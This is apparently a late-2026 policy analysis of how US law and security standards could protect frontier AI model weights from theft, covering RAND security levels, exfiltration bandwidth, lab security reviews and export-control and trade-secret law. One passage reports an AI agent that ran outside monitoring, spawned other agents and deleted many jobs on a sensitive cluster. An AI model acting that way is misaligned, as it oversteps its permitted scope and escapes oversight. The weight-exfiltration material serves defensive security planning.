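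That independence is one of the main arguments for openness. Trump's June order requires vendors to get government approval before disabling AI systems that American forces depend on, but a military with its own copy of an open-weight model would have less need for that protection. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model directly, and let small companies adapt one without paying its developer for every answer. Just Security noted that some American companies have already built products on Chinese open-weight models, and warned that sanctions could disrupt those products.

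People who worry about misuse also start from the fact that nobody can take the model back. The developer cannot ban a user, and anyone with modest resources can train the safeguards away. Anthropic argued in February that open release of distilled models multiplies the danger because it spreads their capabilities beyond any single government's control. According to ASIS International, a security professionals' association, Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they build.

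Supporters of openness reply that the right measure is how much a new model adds to what criminals can already do with existing models and published information. They add that defenders also get the model and can use it to find and fix weaknesses first. This argument is convincing for a model that only matches what is already available, but much weaker for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous ability, because the developer has to rely on its own tests and cannot undo a mistake.

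The dispute is also international. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, and scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai read NSTM-4 as a new round of technology control that reflects American unease about them. Kratsios said that models built by copying American ones do not deserve to be called open, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. As of October, the United States had not imposed a blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models and was trying to strengthen American ones, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

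A policy that made every set of weights a protected asset would conflict with that effort. A policy that covered only secret weights would let a company escape its duties by publishing the model. Treating the theft of a model as a national emergency would also be odd if the developer could lawfully publish an equally capable one the next day and the same foreign spies could download it. Treating the two cases differently might be justified if the stolen model was more capable than any public one or lacked safeguards. Either way, the reason for protection would be what the model can do rather than who owns it.

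### How far the objections succeed

The statute covers "virtual" assets, so a file of model weights is eligible for protection. This does not help against theft, because the statute addresses an asset's incapacity or destruction, and copying a file causes neither.

HSPD-7's references to exploitation support a better objection to the claim that copying model weights falls outside the infrastructure model. Paragraph 29 called for protecting nuclear materials in hospitals, factories and universities, and during transport. The directive therefore covered things that a thief could take and use elsewhere, as well as plants that might stop working, and this is a real precedent for worrying about who obtains copied weights.

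Nuclear security is a poor guide to methods for protecting model weights, however, because nuclear material exists in fixed quantities. Inspectors can weigh it, a theft leaves a shortage, and recovering the missing amount ends the danger. Model weights can be stolen by copying, so inspectors who checked a developer's servers after a theft would still find every file present.

The strongest objection is that every copy of the weights sits on a machine in a building, where guards, staff checks and controls on outgoing data can make it harder to steal. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, recommends encrypting weights in use and strictly limiting access to them. Site security could prevent many thefts, and much of what CISA teaches about insiders and intruders would be useful to a developer.

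Toner's examples show that the theft of model weights is a practical danger. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. She estimated that a leading model's weights file was probably several terabytes, roughly the amount the hackers took.

Her other examples show the limits of site security. In 2023 an intruder read OpenAI's internal messages and learned how it developed its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of taking confidential material, much of it about the company's AI chips. A valuable training method may fit in a single sentence, and a researcher can take it to a new employer without copying anything. Site security also has to work everywhere the weights are held, including at contractors' sites, and it can't prevent distillation or help after a copy has leaked.

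Another objection is that a stolen copy soon loses its value, even though nobody can recall it. Newer models appear every few months, and rivals catch up. In April, Michigan Public (2026) cited a Stanford report that found the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". If so, a Chinese developer that stole a current American model would gain much less than it would have in 2023.

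This is largely right about commercial advantage. Suppose open-weight models match a new frontier model six months after its release. A thief who copies the frontier model two months after release has a four-month lead over the public, while one who copies the finished model two months before release has an eight-month lead. The earliest copies are therefore the most valuable, and protection matters less with each month that passes.

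American policy may lengthen this period, though. According to The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power overseas. If restrictions on chips slow rival developers, a stolen model will stay ahead of their own models for longer, and they will have more reason to want one.

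The danger to the public may not fade at the same rate. A stolen model keeps the abilities it had when it was taken, and the thief may improve it by giving it new tools or training it further. It may become less useful for hacking as defenders use newer models to find and fix the same flaws. If it could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen, that help would probably remain useful for longer, because vaccines take longer to develop and distribute than software updates.

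## Security standards for weights and the sites that hold them

Nobody can recall stolen weights, so protecting them mostly means preventing theft. HSPD-7 allows for this by defining "protect" as reducing the vulnerability of infrastructure in order to "deter, mitigate, or neutralize" terrorist attacks. In the national plan's risk formula, vulnerability is the chance that an attack succeeds, whether by putting a data centre out of operation or by obtaining a working copy of the weights.

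Vulnerability also depends on the attacker. A locked server room may stop a burglar but not an intelligence service that has recruited someone with a key. A useful standard for weights therefore has to specify which attackers the defences should stop.

### RAND's five levels

The security scale that AI developers and their critics most often use comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights. These fall into nine groups, ranging from software flaws and stolen credentials to physical entry, compromised suppliers and pressure on staff. Attackers had already used the vast majority against real systems. Eight were probably beyond amateurs and criminals but feasible for states, so a company that prepared only for criminals could overlook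 them.

RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Intended attacker | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted storage, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
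| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central control of copies, approval by more than one person, software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

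Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it. RAND offered these lists of safeguards as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

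The safeguards needed for each level will also change. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the study, warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If a criminal group can do in 2027 what only a state could do in 2024, the safeguards listed for SL3 in 2024 will no longer stop it.

### The main defences

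Keeping fewer copies gives a thief fewer places to try, as the leak formula showed. RAND considered it critical even at SL2 to hold all copies on a few monitored systems, because many other controls depend on knowing where the copies are.

RAND's experts disagreed about how far to reduce the number of people with access to model weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can ease the conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to read or copy its weights. Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions also prevents one dishonest employee from carrying them out alone.

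Ordinary encryption makes weights unreadable to someone who copies the file from a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware. The weights' owner releases the key only after receiving proof of the hardware's identity and the software it is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, although it was not ready for large-scale use in mid-2024.

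Hardware protection for weights still has gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and that chipmakers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

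A developer can also keep the machines that hold weights off any network connected to the internet. This is practical for training and internal research. A service open to the public has to let customers reach the model, so its defence depends more on limiting how much data can leave.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. The time it takes to leave a site depends on the speed of the outgoing connection:

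At 10 gigabits per second: 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At 1 megabit per second: 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

If the hardware enforces the lower limit, the limit holds even when a thief has taken control of the software undetected. Staff then have three months to detect the theft, and the model may be nearly out of date by the time the copy is complete. However, the limit has to cover the total taken from all sites, because a thief who could take a different tenth of the file from each of ten sites would need only nine days.

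Serving many users makes a low limit impractical. Suppose a million people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second, and each token takes four bytes:

1,000,000 × 50 × 4 × 8 bits = 1.6 gigabits per second

A bandwidth limit high enough to serve those customers would let a terabyte out in about 83 minutes, while a limit of one megabit per second would serve only 625 of them. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this defence. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

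Compressing the answers would allow a lower limit on outgoing traffic. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model shorten its answers and then compressed the result to about 3 per cent of the original size. In the example above, that would cut the necessary traffic to 48 megabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte would take about 46 hours to send out.

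In another test, with a much tighter limit, a small model asked a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about the small model's attempt at a problem, so only ten bits of information had to leave the larger model. Of the problems that the small model had first failed but stronger models had solved, it then solved 23 to 72 per cent on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. But on several benchmarks it did about as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from reconsidering its work. The method cannot yet replace sending customers full answers.

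Training sites serve no outside customers, so they can operate under a much lower limit, but that limit would slow the off-site backups that protect against a fire or power failure. At one megabit per second, the 14-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example would take about three and a half years to reach another site, so staff would have to carry it there on encrypted disks.

### What laboratories claim and reviewers found

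Leading American developers appear to be at about SL3. Anthropic has its own scale, and its ASL-3 standard includes measures to protect weights from theft. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company aims to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop those attackers.

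Anthropic listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly identity checks on staff with special cloud privileges. The public version of the report withheld caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six. The company expects weight theft to become more tempting as it closes other routes to its models' abilities, such as distillation.

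Google DeepMind recommends protection roughly in line with SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) points out that Google's framework names the levels but doesn't specify the measures for each. Google explained that it expected those measures to change substantially. The blog ailabwatch saw no reason to find the plans credible, because they are only recommendations and nobody outside Google can hold the company to them.

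On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same range, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places them below SL3. Anthropic's own account fits a rating just below SL3, because RAND's level covers insiders and Anthropic excludes the most sophisticated insiders.

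The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than its cloud providers. It interprets Anthropic's policy as a promise to protect its weights from corporate spies at the companies that host them, and doubts that Anthropic can do so. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied to the post. The dispute shows why a standard has to specify whether a supplier's staff count as insiders, outsiders or neither.

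An incident in Anthropic's August report shows how hard theft could be to detect. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's automated monitoring. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, staff found out only because of the deletion. Nobody stole weights, but a thief who copied them without deleting anything would not have left that clue.

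### Work towards the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. People from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies contributed to its first draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. The draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It focuses on buildings, chips and staff vetting because these take years to prepare.

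Under the draft, each set of protected weights would sit in an "enclave" inside a single building, with strict hardware limits on outgoing data. Only approved software could run there. The wider network could link several sites but would have no outside connections. The building rules are adapted from the government's standard for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets.

This design would protect models that a company uses internally, especially to automate its own AI research, but it does not provide for a public service. It would also obstruct training across several sites, because the four-site run described earlier would have to exchange far more data than an enclave could release. The draft acknowledges that such training may be infeasible and suggests daily exchanges on physical disks as one speculative alternative.

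The draft also does not settle whether private employers can vet staff well enough to stop foreign intelligence services. A lead agency could help by sharing intelligence or arranging classified contracts, which would strengthen a developer's defences more than further general advice.

A rival might also want research methods and design knowledge, which even a perfect enclave would not fully protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to both and identifies 44 ways they could leak.

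### How a designation could use the scale

Designation alone would not raise a developer's security level. RAND cited a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt US critical infrastructure, and concluded that the requirements and resources in existing sectors were not enough to secure them consistently against foreign states.

An agency could publish the scale as voluntary guidance without waiting for Congress. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop voluntary standards with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These would include checks for tampering with the weights, which RAND's study did not cover. The guidance would have to specify safeguards, because a developer can adopt RAND's labels without committing to particular ones, as Google's framework shows.

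The government could instead make a security level a condition of federal contracts or leases on federal land. The government has the most influence before construction starts, because many SL5 features take a long time to add to a finished site. Unlike Biden's lease conditions, this condition would also need to cover copies of the weights held elsewhere, including those sold under another name. For example, Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 and its generally available Fable 5 have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is.

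If Congress set a legal minimum, it could require SL3 now and a higher level for models that pass specified capability tests. SL5 is not yet achievable, and SL3 alone would largely confirm current practice and leave models open to theft by states. Since experts disagree about the safeguards needed at SL4, the law would work better if it named the attackers a developer must withstand and required realistic tests, as nuclear regulation does. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something similar, with government-defined hazard levels, required safeguards for each, and independent examiners inside the companies.

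Three think tanks have proposed ways to raise security. In his essay for the Institute for Progress, Nevo calls for a national sprint to reach SL5. Regulation alone cannot achieve this, because companies can't buy equipment that nobody has developed. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy focus on data centers in their 2025 report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites that report in support of research grants. The group also wants CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to publish security baselines and, later, enforceable standards.

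Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force to audit data centres' physical security, cybersecurity and staff. CISA would need more people to do this well, and a new law to enforce the results. Independent auditors could do some of the work sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes outside checks of developers' safety and security claims, with four levels of assurance. Auditors need real independence, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company safety frameworks sometimes lacked it.

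Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to fund the research grants through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A national sprint like Nevo's would presumably need public money too. Research may be the smaller expense, because developers would also have to rebuild sites and accept slower work inside them. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the think tank New America, wants the government to give data centre operators incentives to meet security requirements.

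In the earlier illustration, extra security left the developer $150 million a year worse off, so a subsidy slightly above that amount would make the security worth buying. A legal minimum standard could achieve the same protection without a subsidy, but the developer would bear the loss or pass it on to customers.

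## Laws that attach to information rather than to places

US law already protects some information, such as weapon designs, trade secrets and controlled technology, whichever building holds it. Congress wrote none of these laws for AI models, and they differ in what triggers them and whom they bind.

| Law | Trigger | Whom it binds | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Sending a controlled item abroad, or releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the US | Exporters, and anyone abroad who passes the item on | Up to 20 years in prison; fines; loss of export rights |
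| Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 | Taking, copying or knowingly receiving a trade secret | Anyone | Up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft was meant to help a foreign government; damages and court orders |
| Classification rules and the spying statutes | An official's decision to classify information | People with authorised access; the spying statutes bind everyone | Loss of clearance; long prison terms for spying |
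| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | The subject of the information | Anyone, including private inventors | Up to life in prison |
| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | A patent application that could harm national security if published | The applicant and others who know of the order | Loss of the patent; up to two years in prison |

### The export control on model weights

Under the 2018 act, the Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence before anyone sends one abroad, including by emailing a file. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

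In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department added model weights to the list as ECCN 4E091. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Akin Gump, another law firm, notes in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* that the entry excluded models whose weights were freely available. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since a foreign buyer could download the better model.

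The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to make export controls follow model weights. Under the text of its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a model trained abroad on controlled American chips came under US law, as did its later versions. Companies based in the United States or listed allied countries could keep controlled weights in most other countries without a licence, but only in facilities that met certain security requirements. The bureau also warned cloud providers that weights trained on their machines for foreign companies outside this group could easily leave the country.

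The security requirement was the most useful part for preventing theft because it applied before one occurred. The threshold was weaker because it would have missed any capable model trained with less compute.

No company ever had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, that it would not enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, found that the rule was still legally in effect, although many people had taken the announcement for a repeal. The Commerce Department sent a replacement to the White House on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News.

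The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm analysis *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions the rule removed. No entry on the control list now names model weights. General restrictions still apply to exports to embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and some military users.

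The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the site will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model. The rule controls the supply of chips rather than their rental, so it applies whether or not renting a chip is itself an export. It does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia.

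Export controls also leave a gap in protection against theft. A thief who takes a model in California and sells it to an American company in Texas has exported nothing, and a foreign hacker will ignore the licence requirement. The government can still use licences to guard against theft by attaching security conditions that bind the developer, as it did in the 2025 rule. Those conditions would have covered copies abroad, but not those in American data centres.

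### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by private letter. It has often done so to stop chipmakers supplying particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent such a letter to Anthropic about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It covered every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Just Security called that breadth unprecedented.

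Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls altogether. Anthropic said the first organisations to regain access were ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

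The order therefore caused the kind of outage that infrastructure protection is meant to prevent. It also did nothing to secure the weights, because it restricted who could use the models, not how Anthropic stored the weights.

Its legal basis is doubtful. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights never leave the country when a customer abroad sends a question to an American server and gets an answer back. Mayer Brown notes that the department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to software as something other than an export. The remote-access bill that the House had passed in January also suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked the power.

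The department could argue that access amounts to a transfer because customers can distil a model from its answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rules cover source code, which programmers write, but exclude object code, the version that machines run. The department does not treat sharing object code with a foreign national in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code with great effort. Distillation looks similar, but access to the weights themselves would probably count as a transfer, according to the essay, so export law fits a copied file better than a hosted service.

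The essay also treats ECCN 4E091 as unavailable to Lutnick on the grounds that the administration had rescinded it in 2025, but GAO's decision, issued a month before the letter, shows that the entry was still in the regulations. However, the entry covered exports of weights, so it would not have helped the department control access to a hosted model.

An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the law. The controls ended a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. Members of Congress also objected to the process. A letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), asked whether any general control would go through public comment and review by other agencies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the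 Anthropic order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Trade secrets and economic espionage

The Economic Espionage Act fits a stolen model better than any of the other laws. Congress listed copying, downloading and transmitting among the ways to commit the crime, so prosecutors do not have to show that the owner lost anything. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. The weights of a closed model easily meet the first condition and should meet the second if the developer has ordinary security, but published weights meet neither.

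The case of Linwei Ding shows how the law applies to AI. Ding was a software engineer at Google who worked on the systems that run the company's AI supercomputers. For about a year, starting in May 2022, he copied confidential files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. During that time he became involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that Ding would appear to be at work while he was in China.

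Google did not work out what he had taken until the end of 2023, and prosecutors charged him in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he meant or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The evidence included his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he offered to help the country build up its computing infrastructure.

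The conviction came more than three and a half years after the first upload. That is normal for a complicated prosecution, but several generations of AI models appeared in the meantime. Ding worked in California, where the FBI could search his home, whereas a hacker employed by a foreign intelligence service may never enter a country that would extradite him.

Trade secret law covers attempt and conspiracy as well as completed theft, so the FBI can step in before a copy leaves the building if it hears of the plan. Owners can also sue, and in extraordinary circumstances a court can order marshals to seize a stolen file before the defendant knows about the case. The law protects only secrets that their owners have taken reasonable measures to keep, which gives developers a reason to secure their weights beforehand, although that standard is much lower than what it would take to stop a state.

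The act reaches conduct abroad if the offender is American or if someone took a step towards the crime in the United States. Copying weights from an American server would meet the second condition. Under a law signed in January 2023, the president can also sanction foreign companies that knowingly benefit from serious trade-secret theft. Sanctions can make it harder for a company to sell a product built on copied weights, though they cannot delete the copy. Distillation is harder to punish under these laws because federal law treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn a secret.

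### Classified information and restricted data

Ordinary classification covers information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so a developer's commercial weights normally aren't covered. But if the Pentagon paid a company to train a model further on secret documents, officials could classify the resulting weights, and everyone who handled them would need a clearance.

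The Atomic Energy Act goes further. It defines "restricted data" as all data about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the material in them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies regardless of who discovered the information, so a private inventor's idea can be secret from the moment he has it, or "born secret", as lawyers call it.

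In 2001 the Department of Energy classified as restricted data parts of a process for enriching uranium with lasers, which Silex Systems, a private Australian company, had developed. The case is the closest American precedent for putting a company's own technology under government secrecy. The weights of a model that could explain in detail how to build a hydrogen bomb might contain restricted data, but Congress would have to create a similar category to cover frontier models in general.

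Such a category would bind private developers and apply as soon as a model reached a given capability, wherever the company kept it. It would also severely burden a business with millions of customers. Staff would need clearances, as would cloud companies' engineers who could access the weights, and many foreign researchers could not get one. A developer might also have to withdraw copies of the weights from data centres abroad.

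The Silex case is a partial reply. A company can sell enriched uranium while the method of producing it stays secret, and AI developers already sell a model's answers while keeping its weights secret. The public could therefore use a model whose weights were classified, but secrecy would limit where the developer could run it and who could maintain the machines. Confidential computing would have to improve before it could remove much of that burden. A government could reduce the burden by classifying only a few models with exceptional military uses.

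The Invention Secrecy Act is narrower and applies to patent applications. Defence agencies can examine an application, and if they think publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the office can renew it. About 6,000 orders were in force in recent years, mostly on inventions the government had funded. Applicants can claim compensation for losses caused by an order.

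The act could cover a new training method or chip design, but a developer can keep a weights file without applying for a patent. Developers also usually don't apply for patents on methods they want to hide from rivals, because a patent discloses the invention, so the agencies may never see those methods. An order under the act restrains only people who know about it, and it would do little to deter a thief who is already willing to break the law.

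### Publishing weights and free speech

Free speech becomes an issue when the government tries to stop a developer from publishing its own model. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the source code of encryption software was protected speech and that requiring a license to export it was unconstitutional. The ruling is not binding precedent because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules.

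Weights are harder to classify than source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while nobody can read weights in the ordinary sense. Researchers do share weights to communicate results, though. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers their classification unsettled but argues that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections. In other areas, the Supreme Court has required that licensing officials decide quickly and that applicants have prompt access to a court.

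The nuclear precedent also leaves the question open. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the Atomic Energy Act could be used to stop a private writer from publishing.

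The free-speech objection applies to controls on open-weight models, and the 2025 rule largely avoided it by exempting published weights. It does not extend to theft, because someone who breaks into a server has no free-speech right to the weights, and a developer that wants to keep them secret has no plan to publish them. A control on publishing would also have to work the first time, because developers lose control of weights once they are public (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

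### The executive orders of 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, covers models based on their ability rather than where they run. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and it remains in force. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose which partners get it early.

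The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing of new models. It imposes no duty to protect weights and no penalty for not taking part. Because the tests measure hacking ability, they could miss a model dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers might decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short, and that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

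The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that section deals with AI as a tool for crime. A second directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June, is more relevant to theft because it directs defence and intelligence agencies to help companies improve the security of data centres and advanced AI technology. The agencies can offer information, joint testing and technical support.

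The administration imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after signing an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A developer may therefore feel less free to refuse than the order's text suggests. In August, five Democratic senators complained of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They warned that customers who could not rely on American models would turn to Chinese ones, and asked for a statutory framework.

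A third order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 29 September, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, which is why the November chip rule uses the new term. The order did not change statutes, which still use the old one.

### The Senate bill

Senator Mark Warner had already proposed a statute, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061). It would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before releasing it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would also set up a registry, and developers would have to enter each frontier model in it before release.

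The bill defines a frontier model as any model that performs at a high level, or could do so after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board of officials and outside experts would design the tests. Defining models by capability avoids the weakness of the 10²⁶ threshold, but a developer might not know whether the bill covered its model until the board had finished its work.

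A developer that failed to give the NSA access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the agency's security guidance. The minimum for a full year would be $36.5 million, or 0.07 per cent of a company's revenue if it earned $50 billion, but the bill sets no upper limit. This fine does not apply to a developer that only fails to register. Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and let the NSA examine it. The developer of an open-weight model could not fully withdraw it once other people had downloaded it.

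The NSA could not block a release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the scheme as a mandatory checkpoint without a licence, and notes that the bill does not specify what happens if the tests take longer than 21 days.

The bill has two larger gaps as a protection against theft. It sets no security standard for weights and provides only for recommendations from the board. The duty also begins shortly before release, so it would not cover a model a developer used only internally, or a copy saved months earlier during training, when stealing it would give a thief the longest lead.

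The access requirement could even add to the risk. If the NSA kept its own copy, a model stored at 20 sites would be stored at 21. In the earlier example, with a 1 per cent risk at each site, the annual chance of a leak would rise from 18.2 to 19.0 per cent. The real increase could be much smaller, because the NSA is probably harder to steal from than a commercial data centre and might be able to examine the model on the developer's own machines.

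The bill has made little progress. Warner introduced it on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026). AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) recorded no cosponsors in August. King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Representative Jay Obernolte put forward a separate oversight bill in the House in July. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would face the same deadline.

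### Comparison with infrastructure designation

The table compares the tools as they stand in December 2026, except where it describes a law that Congress has not passed.

| Tool | Prevents loss of service? | Prevents copying? | Follows the copy abroad? | Binds private firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure designation | Helps, through planning and voluntary support | Only as far as better site security does | No | Not by itself |
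| Export controls | No; the June order caused an outage | Only if licences carry security conditions | Yes in law, but hard to enforce against a thief | Yes |
| Trade-secret and espionage law | No | Deters it, and sometimes stops an attempt | Yes, if part of the crime took place in the US | Yes |
| Ordinary classification | No | Yes, through strict handling rules | Spying laws can, if the US can arrest the offender | Mainly through contracts |
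| A "restricted data" category for AI (not enacted) | No; could restrict service | Yes, through strict handling rules | Same as ordinary classification | Yes |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No | Stops publication, not theft | Bars foreign patent filings | Yes, if they apply for a patent |
| Executive Order 14409 | Indirectly, by helping defenders prepare | No | No | No |
| S. 5061 (not enacted) | Indirectly, through testing | No | No | Yes |
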